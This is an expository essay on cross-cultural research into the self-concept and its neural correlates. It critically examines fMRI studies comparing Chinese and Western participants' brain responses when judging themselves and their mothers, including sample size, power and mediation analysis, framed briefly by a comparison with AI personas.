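# Culture, the Neural Self and the Definiteness of Character in Humans and AI Personas

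## The self-concept across cultures and how brain scans measure it

The self-concept is what a person believes and remembers about their own traits, roles and body. It differs from character, which is a person's lasting dispositions to think, feel and act in certain ways. Someone's picture of themselves can shift while their dispositions stay quite steady, and the reverse is also possible. The self-concept varies across cultures, and since the 2000s researchers have looked for those differences in the brain. Their findings seem to weaken a common assumption that a human being has a more definite character than an AI persona, the character that a language model displays by default or when a prompt asks for it. A few lines of text can turn a model from a patient tutor into a sarcastic pirate, whereas a patient human teacher will presumably still be patient next week. Yet Japanese students describe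 themselves differently depending on whom they imagine being with, and in some Chinese samples the same patch of frontal cortex responds about equally when people judge their own traits and their mother's. These findings suggest that the human self-concept is fluid, but they don't by themselves show that human character is as unsettled as a persona.

### Independent and interdependent selves

Most of this research starts from a theoretical paper, *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991), which distinguished two forms of self-construal, or how people define themselves in relation to others. People with an independent self-construal see themselves as separate individuals whose own abilities, preferences and traits explain what they do. People with an interdependent self-construal see themselves as participants in relationships, and base their actions largely on what the others involved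 think, feel and expect. Markus and Kitayama linked the independent view with the United States and much of Western Europe, and the interdependent view with Japan, China and other Asian cultures, as well as African, Latin American and many southern European ones.

They drew the difference as a diagram. A large circle stands for the self, smaller circles around it stand for mother, father, friends and co-workers, and crosses mark pieces of self-knowledge. A cross inside the self circle alone represents something like "I am creative", which holds regardless of who else is present. A cross where the self overlaps another circle represents something like "I am very polite in front of my professor". Everybody has both sorts of self-knowledge, but on this theory people vary in which sort is richer in memory and does more to guide their behaviour. Chiao, Harada and colleagues (2009), in *Neural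 Basis of Individualistic and Collectivistic Views of Self*, give a neater pair of examples, "I am honest" and "When talking to my mother, I am honest".

Much of the early evidence came from how people describe themselves and others. Markus and Kitayama report a study by Shweder and Bourne in which 46 per cent of Americans' descriptions of acquaintances mentioned no context, against 20 per cent of Indians' descriptions. The Indian respondents tended to say what someone did, where, and with whom. Cousins had American and Japanese students answer the question "Who am I?" twenty times. The Americans gave more traits ("I am optimistic"), while the Japanese gave more concrete activities and roles ("I play tennis on the weekend"). When Cousins instead asked students to describe themselves at home, with friends and at school, the Japanese used more trait words than the Americans, who now qualified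 their answers ("I am sometimes lazy at home").

So the Japanese students readily ascribed traits to themselves once they knew which situation they were describing. This suggests that they saw themselves as having settled characteristics but attached them to particular situations, while the Americans attached them to the person in general.

Markus and Kitayama describe how people construe themselves, so their claim that an interdependent self changes its structure with the social context, and is therefore not a bounded whole, need not count against definite character. They also deny that interdependence merges self and other, and note that adjusting to other people takes a lot of self-control. They present the independent and interdependent construals as tendencies of whole populations, with plenty of variation inside each, and they suspected that the American pattern might fit white middle-class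 men best. A simple division between East and West has not held up well. Blevins and Tsai, in *Neural Evidence for Cultural Variation in Emotion*, note that Latin American and Latino samples share features of East Asian interdependence but express emotion more as European Americans do, which suggests that there are several ways of being interdependent.

### Putting a number on self-construal

Because nationality is such a rough guide, researchers often measure each person's self-construal. *The Measurement of Independent and Interdependent Self-Construals* (Singelis, 1994) provides a common 24-item questionnaire, in which respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Twelve statements concern independence, such as "Speaking up during a class is not a problem for me", and twelve concern interdependence, such as "I have respect for the authority figures with whom I interact".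 A later 30-item version, reproduced in SPARQtools' *Self-Construal Scale*, includes "I act the same way no matter who I am with". That item comes closer than most to measuring character, but it still records what respondents believe about their behaviour, and nobody checks their answers against how they behave.

Chiao and colleagues computed a single index from the 24 items:

index = mean independence score − mean interdependence score

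A person who averages 5.5 on the independence items and 4.7 on the interdependence items has an index of +0.8. The index could range from −6 to +6. Chiao and colleagues called participants with a positive index individualists and those with a negative index collectivists. Seven of their ten individualists were Japanese, and nine of their fourteen collectivists were white Americans. The individualists' average index was 0.56 and the collectivists' was −0.54, so the two groups differed by only about a point.

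The subtraction also loses information. Singelis treated independence and interdependence as separate dimensions that coexist in the same person. Someone who agrees strongly with all 24 statements and someone who rejects all 24 both get an index of zero. Psychologists also dispute whether such scales detect cultural differences reliably, which is a problem when researchers use the index to explain brain data.

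### The self-reference task

Most of the imaging studies use a task that began as a memory experiment. Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977), in *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, showed 32 students 40 adjectives one at a time, each after a short question. Some questions were about the size of the letters, some were about whether the word rhymed with another word or meant the same as it, and the rest were "Describes you?". The students pressed a button for yes or no. Then, without warning, the experimenters gave them three minutes to write down every adjective they could remember. The students were best at recalling the adjectives that had followed "Describes you?".

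Psychologists call this advantage the self-reference effect. Many later experiments replaced the questions about spelling or meaning with questions about another person, often a celebrity. *Semantic knowledge of words is necessary to produce an incidental self-reference effect* (Paff, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of judging whether Angelina Jolie is confident. This comparison is fairer because both judgements are about a person.

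Symons and Johnson (1997), in *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory*, pooled 129 comparisons and expressed each as a standardised difference, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of scores. The memory advantage of self-judgement was 0.65 over tasks about word meaning and 0.35 over judgements of other people. The advantage over judging others was smaller when the other person was an intimate, such as a mother, than when the participant did not know them intimately, but it did not vanish. All but six of the comparisons came from the United States or Canada. Thinking about one's mother therefore helps memory in North America too, and cultures might differ in how much it helps.

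Symons and Johnson explain the effect by ordinary memory processes. People know a great deal about themselves and use that knowledge constantly, so when they relate a word to themselves, they connect it to many other memories and sort it into familiar categories. The same should happen, to a lesser degree, when they relate a word to someone they know very well.

In 2002 Zhu and Zhang reported that Chinese participants remembered words they had judged in relation to their mother about as well as words they had judged in relation to themselves. In *Cultural differences in beliefs and believing about the self*, Han (2022) contrasts this result with Western studies in which participants remembered words judged in relation to themselves better than those judged in relation to a mother or best friend. Han interprets the difference as reflecting distinct cultural beliefs about the self. The memory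 finding prompted a brain-imaging comparison of Chinese and Western students, which Zhu and Zhang published with Fan and Han in 2007.

The memory finding has a fair amount of support within Chinese samples, but the evidence for a difference between cultures is weaker. In the research that *Influence of acculturation on the ERP correlates of self- and other-referencing* surveys, Chinese participants remember more after thinking about a close other, usually a parent, but apparently not after thinking about a distant one. Gong and Chen (2026), in *The Narrowing Self*, found a mother advantage comparable to the self advantage in participants with few depressive tendencies, and a weaker mother advantage in participants with many. But *Cross-cultural differences in social and self-referential memory are magnified with age* reports a direct comparison in which, contrary to the researchers' expectations,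 young Taiwanese adults remembered self-related words better than words about a close other by about the same margin as young Americans.

Another possible explanation for the Chinese result is prior knowledge. Participants who judge trait words draw on what they already know about the person, and *The influence of the ownership effect on Chinese children's learning performance* raises the possibility that Chinese participants simply know more about their mothers that matches what they know about themselves. Experiments can avoid this problem by replacing trait words with arbitrary items that participants learn belong to them, to their mother or to someone else. Chinese participants still show a memory advantage for the mother's items in such experiments, including Gong and Chen's study, where the link between item and mother was also temporary. Prior knowledge of the mother's traits therefore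 can't fully explain the result, though it may well inflate the effect in the trait-word version, which was the one used in the brain scans.

### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of nerve cells (neurons) indirectly, through blood flow. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds, which slightly changes the magnetic signal that the scanner picks up. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. In the study by Chiao and colleagues, each voxel was a cube three millimetres on a side, which in the cortex holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the scanner took a complete set of measurements every two seconds.

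The signal during a single task means little by itself, because reading a word and pressing a button also increase blood flow in parts of the brain. Researchers therefore compute a contrast, the difference in signal between two conditions. They first model how the blood signal should rise and fall if a voxel responds to a given type of trial. Fitting this model to the recording gives each voxel an estimated response strength for each condition, and they subtract one estimate from the other. Chiao and colleagues, for example, included trials on which participants only judged whether a sentence was in italics. Subtracting the response on these trials from the response on self-judgement trials removes much of the signal from seeing a sentence and pressing a button.

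Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a voxel's response is 0.6 when a participant judges herself, 0.5 when she judges her mother and 0.2 when she judges a public figure. The self-minus-public-figure contrast is 0.4 and the self-minus-mother contrast is 0.1. So the size of a "self" response depends heavily on who the other person is. A contrast near zero means that the two conditions drew similar responses, which may both have been strong. And a claim about culture needs one more subtraction:

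(self − mother, Western group) − (self − mother, Chinese group)

Two groups can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance while differing very little, especially when each contains about a dozen people. Finding a significant self–mother difference in one group but not the other is therefore not enough to show that the groups differ.

A scan covers tens of thousands of voxels, and if researchers test them all, some will pass by chance. To reduce this risk, researchers can set a stricter threshold or test only a region of interest chosen in advance. Chiao and colleagues tested a preselected region for their main hypothesis. They averaged the locations of the peak responses in ten earlier studies of self-knowledge and drew a sphere with an eight-millimetre radius around that point, which covers about 80 voxels at their scanning resolution. This protects against searching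 the brain for a favourable spot, but it misses any effects outside the sphere. Averaging over the sphere also removes differences among the voxels inside it.

Their sphere lay in the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), the inner surface of the front of the brain, where the two hemispheres face each other behind the forehead. Two neighbouring regions, the anterior and posterior cingulate cortex, often come up in the same studies. The anterior cingulate cortex lies behind the mPFC and curves around the front end of the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres. The posterior cingulate cortex is further back along the midline. The temporoparietal junction (TPJ) is on the side of the brain, above and behind the ear.

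Blevins and Tsai associate the mPFC with social thinking, including reflection about oneself, and the TPJ with working out what other people believe. They also warn against reverse inference, which means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. The mPFC is active in many tasks, some of them about other people, so a strong response there is weak evidence that someone is thinking about themselves.

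### Four measurements that go by the name of overlap

When researchers write that self and mother "overlap", they may have measured any of four things.

Studies that report an overlap between self and other may have relied on self-report, where participants rate how close or similar they are to the other person. Markus and Kitayama describe an indirect version, in which American students judged themselves to be less like another person than that person was like them. This asymmetry usually indicates richer knowledge of the self, and Indian students did not show it. Zhu and Zhang found overlap in memory, with participants recalling or recognising words about the self and words about the other equally well. Overlap in activation means that the average signal in some brain region is about the same for judgements of self and other.

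Overlap in activity pattern is a finer measure. Researchers list the response of every voxel in the region during self-judgement, do the same for mother-judgement, and correlate the two lists. In a region of four voxels, for example, the responses for the self might be 4, 1, 4 and 1. If the responses for the mother are 1, 4, 1 and 4, both averages are 2.5 and activation overlaps completely, but the patterns are opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the responses for the mother are also 4, 1, 4 and 1, the average is still 2.5, but the correlation is +1. A study that reports only the regional average cannot distinguish these two cases, and the 2007 comparison of Chinese and Western students relied on activation.

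## Brain activity when people judge themselves and their close relatives

Zhu, Zhang, Fan and Han ran the 2007 comparison to see whether the memory difference between Chinese and Western participants had a counterpart in the brain, and they concluded that it did. They took the results to mean that Chinese people use the mPFC to represent both themselves and their mothers, while Westerners use it only for themselves. In 2022 Han still described beliefs about the self as differing widely between societies and having distinct neural correlates. The 2007 data support the narrower claim that the difference in mPFC activity between judging oneself and judging one's mother was probably larger in one small group of students than in another.

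### How Zhu and colleagues ran the experiment

Zhu and colleagues scanned 13 Chinese and 13 Western students in Beijing. In three conditions, the students decided whether a trait adjective described themselves, their mother or a public figure. In a fourth, they judged its font. The font trials control for reading and pressing a button, and the public-figure trials also control for judging people in general. The public-figure trials do not control for familiarity, however, since people know themselves and their mothers far better than they know a politician or a film star.

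In both groups, the mPFC responded more strongly to judgements about the self than to judgements about a public figure. The mother minus public figure contrast also showed mPFC activity in the Chinese students, but none passed the threshold in the Western students. The Chinese students' peak Z was 3.49, meaning that the difference at the strongest voxel was about three and a half standard errors above zero. Chance would produce a value that high about once in 4,000 tries at a single voxel chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence when the voxel is the strongest of tens of thousands.

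Zhu and colleagues then averaged the response over a small region of the mPFC and compared self with mother. The region responded more to the self in the Western students (t(12) = 2.624), but the difference was not significant in the Chinese students (t(12) = 1.138). Each t value is the average difference divided by its standard error, and the 12 is one less than the number of participants in each group.

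They also tested whether the gap between conditions differed between the groups (the interaction between culture and reference). The result was F(1,24) = 6.67, with a p-value of about 0.016. If the two populations had the same gap, a group difference at least this large would occur in about 16 in 1,000 experiments.

The result is appealing largely because it fits earlier findings on memory. In Zhu and Zhang's 2002 work, Chinese participants remembered mother words about as well as self words, and now the mPFC seemed to respond to both about equally. But a match between two group averages is weak evidence that one produces the other. It would be better to know whether the people with similar activation for self and mother also have similar memory for both. *Neural responses for evaluating self and mother traits in adolescence* (Van der Cruijsen, Buisman and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier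 test of this kind in participants aged 7 to 13. The children remembered words about their mother better than words about themselves, while the young adolescents remembered words about themselves better. A larger memory advantage for the self was associated with more activity for self than for mother in the lower part of the mPFC and the neighbouring anterior cingulate. So memory and activation may well be linked, but the balance between self and mother apparently also depends on age.

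### What 13 people per group can show

The weak step is the one from t(12) = 1.138 to "the same". A non-significant result means that the researchers did not detect a difference. Perhaps there was none, or perhaps it was too small or too variable to show up in 13 people. Reading a null result as sameness is a common fallacy, and a little arithmetic shows how much room it leaves here. Dividing t by the square root of the number of participants gives the average difference in units of how much that difference varies from person to person:

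Chinese students: 1.138 ÷ √13 ≈ 0.32

Western students: 2.624 ÷ √13 ≈ 0.73

With 13 participants, a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) extends about 0.60 either side of each figure. The true self–mother difference among Chinese students could therefore be as large as 0.92, more than the 0.73 that Zhu and colleagues took as a separation between self and mother in the Western group.

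Showing that two things are the same requires an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how small a difference counts as negligible and then show that the true difference lies within that margin. If the margin is half a standard deviation, which is generous, the usual test requires the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to fit entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. With 13 participants, the interval extends 0.49 each way, so the test can succeed only if the observed difference is almost exactly zero. For the Chinese students, the interval reaches 0.81, so the test fails. Even if the true difference were zero, a study would need about 36 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

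The interaction is stronger evidence because it tests the difference between the groups directly, and its positive result supports the claim that their responses differed. It can't show that the gap in the Chinese group was zero, or that Western students' mPFC doesn't respond to their mothers. The second claim rests on another null result. No mother-minus-public-figure activity was detected in the Western group, but again, 13 people may have been too few to detect it.

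A smaller problem is that Zhu and colleagues reported the Western self–mother difference at p < 0.01, which is too low. For t(12) = 2.624, a two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives about 0.02, and even a one-tailed test gives about 0.011. The result still passes the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the evidence that Western participants separated self from mother is weaker than reported.

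The choice of region matters more. Zhu and colleagues centred their sphere separately for each group. This makes some sense, because a fixed sphere might cover the active spot in one group and miss it in the other. But the group comparison then used measurements from different places. If the difference in activity between judging oneself and judging one's mother varies across the mPFC, moving the sphere can create a group difference or hide one. Centring a region on a peak also tends to overstate the response to whichever condition produced the peak, because peaks occur partly where random noise raised the measured response to that condition. Chiao and colleagues avoided both problems by using other researchers' studies to fix their sphere's location in advance.

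Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Let *d* be the true difference between the groups' self–mother gaps, in standard deviations. With 13 people in each group, the expected t is roughly

d × √(13/2) ≈ 2.55d

and the result is significant at the 0.05 level if t exceeds 2.06 in either direction. For a medium-sized difference, *d* = 0.5, the expected t is only about 1.3, so the experiment succeeds only when the luck of the sample adds a good deal to it. The table gives the exact chances.

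| True group difference (*d*) | Chance of detecting it with 13 per group | People per group needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 26 |
| 1.0 | 69% | 17 |
| 1.15 | 80% | 13 |

Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 13 people per group, the observed difference must reach about 0.81 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference were 0.5, every experiment that correctly detected it would overstate it by at least 60 per cent. The F value from 2007 corresponds to an observed difference of about 1.0. The cultural difference may well be real, but it is probably a good deal smaller than that.

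The groups also differed in more than culture. The Western students were living abroad, presumably far from their mothers, and distance may affect how people think about their mothers. But Westerners who choose to study in Beijing may be unusually open to Chinese ways of thinking, which would tend to shrink the difference between the groups. A sample of 26 people is too small to show which of these mattered, if either did.

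### Which close others share the activation

In 2012, Wang and colleagues had Chinese adults judge themselves, their mother, their father and their best friend. Activity in the mPFC and anterior cingulate was comparable for self and mother, but higher for the mother than for either the father or the best friend. The similarity between self and mother is another null result, but the difference between the mother and the other two is a positive finding that a general theory of interdependence does not predict. If Chinese participants' mPFC responds to mothers because interdependent people include close others in the self, it should respond similarly to fathers and close friends.

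In 2016, Han, Ma and Wang reported that adults' spouses and children share the activation too. The two experiments do not establish a ranking with mother, spouse and child close to the self and father and friend further out. They used different participants, and a married adult's relationship with their mother may not resemble a student's.

Wuyun, Shu and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Neural Representations of the Self and the Mother for Chinese Individuals* that the mother stands out because mothers do most of the childcare in Chinese culture. That seems plausible, but mothers also do most of the childcare in many Western families, so it doesn't explain a cultural difference unless Chinese and Western mothers differ in some other way.

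Wuyun and colleagues also used a task with no trait judgement. Twenty-six students at two Beijing universities listened to their own name, their mother's name and the names of strangers, and pressed a button whenever they heard one particular stranger's name. The students' own names and their mothers' names both produced more activity in the mPFC and the anterior cingulate than strangers' names did. In the trait task, people might judge their mother by comparing her with themselves, and that comparison alone would produce shared activation. Passive listening makes such a comparison less likely.

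The overlap in that experiment could instead reflect familiarity, because the students knew their own name and their mother's name but not the others. The conditions also differed in repetition, since the researchers played a single name throughout the self condition and a single name throughout the mother condition, but rotated four names in the stranger condition. They found that responses in frontal areas had faded by the second of two runs, attributed this to repetition, and analysed only the first run. Wuyun and colleagues say that the mPFC overlap reported in earlier literature might reflect a common mechanism, or the scans might have been too insensitive to detect a difference.

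Identifying with a group is another kind of interdependence, and it might matter as much as relationships with particular people. Zheng, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *The Neural Representation of Relational- and Collective-Self*, asked 30 Chinese students to judge whether adjectives described their mother, the writer Lu Xun, Chinese people or Americans. In another condition, the students judged only whether each word was positive or negative. The researchers treated the mother as the "relational self" and Chinese people as the "collective self". The students never judged themselves, so the experiment can't show whether either overlaps with the self.

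The mPFC region that Zheng and colleagues examined responded more when participants judged their mother than when they judged Lu Xun or Chinese people in general (both p = 0.001). Its response did not differ detectably between judgements of Chinese people and Americans. Belonging to a nation does not appear to engage the mPFC in the way that a relationship with one's mother does.

The p-values overstate the evidence for this. Zheng and colleagues centred the region on the peak of the contrast between relational and collective conditions, then tested that same contrast inside it, which nearly guarantees a favourable result. Their whole-brain analysis found no significant difference when it compared the mother directly with Chinese people. When they first subtracted the controls (Lu Xun from mother, Americans from Chinese people), the difference covered only 10 adjacent voxels, but their threshold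 required more than 54. Even the basic mother-minus-Lu-Xun effect in the mPFC covered only 28. They calculated that they needed about 20 participants by assuming that the effect would explain 35 per cent of the relevant variance. They call this moderate, but it is very large by the usual benchmarks.

Zheng and colleagues also asked the students to rate their closeness to their mothers on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.38, and the ratings did not correlate with mPFC activity. This result doesn't support the idea that closeness matters, but it is only weak evidence against it, because a sample of 30 people would have revealed only a fairly strong correlation.

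### Western participants who judge their mothers and friends

*Medial prefrontal activity differentiates self from close others* (Heatherton, Wyland and colleagues, 2006) had already compared the self with a close other in Americans. Participants judged whether adjectives described themselves, described their best friend, or were in capital letters. The part of the mPFC that earlier studies had linked to self-judgement responded more strongly when participants judged themselves than when they judged their friend. Heatherton and colleagues acknowledged that people may include intimate others in their self-concept, but concluded that the neural correlates of the self remain distinct.

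The Americans judged a friend, while the Chinese students in the 2007 experiment judged their mothers. Wang and colleagues found less mPFC activity for friends than for mothers within a Chinese sample, so the kind of relationship, rather than culture, could account for some of the difference between the American and Chinese results. A fair comparison would use Western participants who judge their mothers.

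In *Dissociable Neural Systems Supporting Knowledge about Human Character and Appearance*, Moran, Lee and Gabrieli (2011) compared brain activity when 21 people from the community around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged themselves and others. Each participant judged 180 words in relation to themselves, their mother or George Bush, then president. Half of the words described character, such as "honest", and half described appearance, such as "svelte".

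The ventral (lower) part of the mPFC responded more to self and mother than to Bush for character words, but more to the self than to the other two for appearance words. The dorsal (upper) part responded more to character words than to appearance words, and the researchers detected no difference there between the three people. So even within one group of participants, whether an experimenter sees overlap can depend on which part of the mPFC they look at and what they ask about.

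The ventral result surprised Moran and colleagues, and they followed it up outside the scanner. They asked 40 other people how important each person's character and appearance were to their conception of themselves. People rated their own character, their own appearance and their mother's character as important, but their mother's appearance as much less important. The same three things had engaged the ventral mPFC. Moran and colleagues concluded that the region responds to information relevant to the self, which can include information about someone else.

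That would also be a simple explanation of the 2007 result. If the ventral mPFC responds to whatever matters to someone's self-concept, in both China and America, it would respond more strongly to the mother in a culture where a mother's traits matter more to her children's self-concept. The region's function would be the same in both countries. On this view, the scans would measure how much people's mothers matter to their picture of themselves, which is a more modest finding than a different kind of self.

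There are some problems with counting Moran and colleagues' experiment as evidence of self-mother overlap in Westerners, though. The main test on character words compared the self and mother conditions, taken together, with the Bush condition, so a strong response to the self could have produced the result even if the response to the mother was modest. The interaction between type of word and person was only just significant (F(2,40) = 3.29, against a threshold of about 3.23). Moran and colleagues do not give their participants' cultural backgrounds, and MIT draws students from all over the world. Moran and colleagues also say that they designed the experiment to find differences between conditions and that it is poorly suited to identifying similar responses.

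In a much larger study in the Netherlands, Van der Cruijsen and colleagues scanned 143 adolescents aged 11 to 21 as they rated, from 1 to 4, how well short sentences about traits described themselves and their mothers. In a control task, the adolescents sorted similar sentences into categories such as "school" and "appearance". Both kinds of judgement activated the mPFC, the right TPJ and an area on the lower side of the right frontal lobe more than sorting did. Judging themselves produced more activity than judging their mothers in several regions, including the posterior cingulate, but not in the mPFC.

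The absence of a self–mother difference is still a null result, but the sample of 143 people makes it stronger evidence. A difference of half a standard deviation at a voxel would nearly always have passed the initial threshold. Two features of the design could have obscured a difference. The adolescents judged themselves, judged their mothers and did the sorting in three separate scanning runs, so gradual changes in the scanner signal or in their attention could have been mixed up with differences between the conditions. They also answered questions about schoolwork only for themselves. But I would not expect either feature to hide a large difference across the mPFC.

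Adolescents who rated their mothers' traits more positively had more similar mPFC responses to self and mother, while those who rated them more negatively responded relatively more to themselves. Van der Cruijsen and colleagues interpret similar activation as a sign of closeness or warmth in the relationship. They also filmed 93 of the adolescents discussing a source of conflict, such as bedtime or a messy bedroom, with their mothers. The difference between mPFC responses to self and mother was not related to the warmth or negativity that observers recorded in these conversations, which fits poorly with that interpretation.

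A simpler possibility is that the adolescents were giving similar answers to the two sets of questions, as those who thought well of their mothers also tended to think well of themselves (a correlation of 0.42). Similar answers could well produce similar activity, whatever the relationship is like. Either way, the variation within one Dutch sample is a reason not to treat overlap in activation as something that a nationality has or lacks.

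The Dutch result can be reconciled with the Western half of the 2007 experiment, because the two used different baselines. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a Western participant's mPFC response is 0.6 for the self, 0.5 for the mother, 0.4 for a public figure and 0.1 for sorting sentences. The mother produces a difference of 0.4 against sorting, nearly as large as the 0.5 for the self, and the two overlap. She produces a difference of only 0.1 against a public figure, which could easily go undetected in a sample of 13 people. The Dutch data do, however, undermine the conclusion that Westerners use the mPFC to represent only themselves.

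Reviews of the wider literature suggest that brain responses to self and others differ in degree. D'Argembeau's *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* (2013) reports that judgements of self and others activate overlapping parts of the mPFC, but that the self generally produces a stronger response in direct comparisons, especially in the ventral part. Closeness also matters, since the ventral mPFC responds more to friends than to strangers. *Cortical Midline Structures and Autobiographical-Self Processes* combines 22 experiments that compared people's judgements of their own traits with their judgements of someone else's, and also finds a stronger response to the self in the mPFC and anterior cingulate.

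That analysis pooled the coordinates of the peaks that each experiment reported. This method is good at finding where differences tend to occur, but much worse at establishing how often there is no difference, because an experiment in which self and other produced equal responses contributes no peak. The literature may therefore make the separation of self from others look more consistent than it is. Small samples can have the opposite effect, making overlap look more complete than it is.

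### Attempts to repeat the finding

As of late 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the 2007 comparison with new Chinese and Western groups and the same four conditions. Later Chinese experiments repeat the Chinese half, and American and Dutch experiments bear on the Western half, but the cultural claim depends on the difference between the two groups. Comparing results from separate laboratories is a poor substitute, because the scanners, words, baselines and brain regions differ as well as the participants.

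The most closely related studies have produced mixed results. Researchers who scanned bicultural Asian Americans, using Gandhi as the familiar but distant other, unexpectedly found more activity in the dorsal mPFC for the mother than for the self. This fits neither of the patterns from 2007, in which activity was either higher for the self than for the mother or about the same for both. Chen and colleagues (2013) did find a stronger mPFC response to the self than to the mother in Chinese immigrants. Seo, Dujmic and colleagues (2025) have since begun to compare self-referencing and its neural basis in white, Mexican American and Chinese American participants, focusing mainly on memory.

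A convincing replication would need about 64 people per group, roughly five times as many as Zhu and colleagues scanned, to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Before looking at the data, the researchers would have to choose one brain region to analyze in both groups and state how small a difference between self and mother they would treat as no difference. Ideally, participants would also judge their father or a friend, so that the researchers could distinguish a special response to mothers from a general response to close others.

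Even then, a difference between two nationalities would not show which feature of the cultures produced it. In 2010, Ray and colleagues instead related differences in interdependence between individuals to their responses to self and mother. Average activation also has limits, however large the sample. Van der Cruijsen and colleagues say one limitation of their study is that they compared only the strength of activation, and they recommend that later studies compare the patterns of activity for self and close other.

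## Cultural differences in the brain regions used for self-judgement

When researchers compare judgements of self and mother, a group difference may come from how people think about themselves, their mothers, or both. A simpler question is whether cultures differ in the brain regions people use to judge themselves. Researchers still need a baseline to subtract, usually judgements of a public figure, but the result no longer depends on how people think about someone close to them. The main finding so far is that, on average, Western participants show a stronger mPFC response when they judge themselves, while Chinese participants sometimes show a stronger TPJ response.

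### Danish and Chinese participants

Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from a 2014 experiment by Ma and colleagues, *Sociocultural Patterning of Neural Activity during Self-Reflection*. They scanned Danish and Chinese adults who judged whether attributes described themselves or a public figure. The attributes were social (such as roles), mental (such as personality traits) or physical.

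The self-minus-public-figure contrast in the mPFC was larger in the Danish group for all three kinds of attribute. In the TPJ, the Chinese group responded more strongly, specifically when they judged their own social attributes. Participants' interdependence scores on a self-construal questionnaire statistically mediated the group difference in the TPJ.

Ma and colleagues concluded that people in different cultures may learn different strategies for thinking about themselves, which rely to different degrees on the mPFC and the TPJ. The TPJ often responds when people work out what others think, so a Chinese participant who is asked about her social attributes may be more inclined to consider how other people see her. This reading is plausible, but it relies on reverse inference, and the TPJ also responds in other situations, such as when something unexpected draws a person's attention.

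### What a mediation analysis computes

A mediation analysis splits a difference between groups into a part that goes along with some third measurement and a part that does not. Here the groups are Danish (coded 0) and Chinese (coded 1), the outcome is the TPJ response, and the proposed mediator is interdependence. Researchers fit two equations, leaving out the constants and random error:

interdependence = a × group

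TPJ response = c′ × group + b × interdependence

The first equation gives *a*, the difference in average interdependence between the groups. The second gives *b*, the extra TPJ response that goes with each extra point of interdependence among people from the same group, and *c′*, the group difference in TPJ response that remains when interdependence is held constant. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, and adding it to *c′* gives the total group difference in TPJ response.

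Suppose (with invented numbers) that the Chinese participants score 0.6 points higher on interdependence, and that each point is associated with 0.2 more TPJ response. The indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the groups' TPJ responses differ by 0.20, interdependence accounts for 60 per cent of the difference, leaving 0.08. To check whether the indirect effect could be due to chance, researchers often draw thousands of random samples from their own participants, recalculate *a* × *b* for each sample, and see whether nearly all the results fall on the same side of zero.

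Here, "accounts for" describes an arithmetic relationship. It would describe a causal one only if interdependence affected the TPJ response and nothing else produced the association between them. A cross-sectional study, which measures everybody once, can't establish either condition. For example, living with one's family might make someone agree with more of the interdependent statements and also think more about other people's opinions while in the scanner. Then *b* would be positive even if interdependence had no effect on the TPJ.

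The analysis can't establish the direction of influence either. A habit of considering other people's views, which shows up as TPJ activity, might instead lead people to describe themselves as interdependent. Researchers could test this by swapping the two measurements, making TPJ response the mediator and interdependence the outcome. The test of the link between them would give exactly the same p-value, because with group held constant, their association is the same whichever one is treated as the mediator. The other link in the reversed chain would be the group difference in TPJ response, which Ma and colleagues had already found. The reversed model would therefore probably pass as well, so the data alone give little reason to prefer either model.

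The mediation result makes the TPJ difference more interesting than a difference between nationalities alone, because it links brain activity to interdependence, which varies among individuals. But to show that interdependence causes the difference, researchers would have to change people's interdependence and see whether their TPJ response changed too.

### Judging oneself as others would

If Chinese participants consider other people's opinions when they judge themselves, asking everyone to consider those opinions should be informative. Direct self-appraisals are a person's own views of themselves, and reflected self-appraisals are their beliefs about how others see them. *Neural Systems for Reflected and Direct Self-Appraisals in Chinese Young Adults* (Pfeifer, Mahy and colleagues, 2017) studied both in 16 students at Beijing Normal University. The students heard 40 short phrases in Mandarin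 about their social life ("I make friends easily") or their verbal academic ability ("I'm bad at writing"). They answered each one four times, once for themselves and once each as they thought their mother, best friend and classmates would.

Pfeifer and colleagues chose the two topics because earlier research had found Chinese students to be interdependent in social life but quite independent about their studies. They expected direct judgements about social life to resemble reflected judgements, and the Chinese group's results matched this. For social phrases, they detected no difference between the four perspectives in the right TPJ. For academic phrases, the TPJ responded more when students took the perspective of their best friend or classmates than when they answered for themselves. Direct social judgements also produced more activity than direct academic ones in the TPJ and the mPFC.

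The mPFC result complicates the interpretation of the Danish comparison. Chinese students' mPFC responded more in the more interdependent part of their lives, but it should have responded less if a weaker response were a mark of interdependence. Pfeifer and colleagues suggest that the mPFC may be particularly engaged when people think about themselves in relation to others. If so, mPFC activity is not a good measure of how independent someone's self-concept is.

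Pfeifer and colleagues also compared the Chinese students with 12 American graduate students from one of their earlier experiments. The Chinese students showed relatively more TPJ activity when they took the perspective of their peers. Follow-up tests found this difference in academic judgements made from the perspective of classmates and best friends (for the interaction between nationality and perspective in academic judgements, p = 0.029). But the interaction with nationality did not differ detectably between academic and social phrases, so the experiment does not show that the cultural difference is limited to academic judgements.

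Ma and colleagues found more TPJ activity in Chinese participants during direct social judgements. Pfeifer and colleagues expected the same result but did not find it. Their study is the closest thing to a second test of the TPJ finding, but it is only weak evidence against it, because groups this small would usually miss a medium-sized difference.

In the academic questions, Chinese students who more often thought their mother or best friend would disagree with them had more TPJ activity when they took that person's perspective (correlations of −0.76 and −0.74 between agreement and activity). This fits the idea that the TPJ helps people keep track of opinions that differ from their own. But only 15 students had usable answers, and the correlation for classmates, one of the two perspectives where the national difference appeared, was −0.28 and could easily be due to chance.

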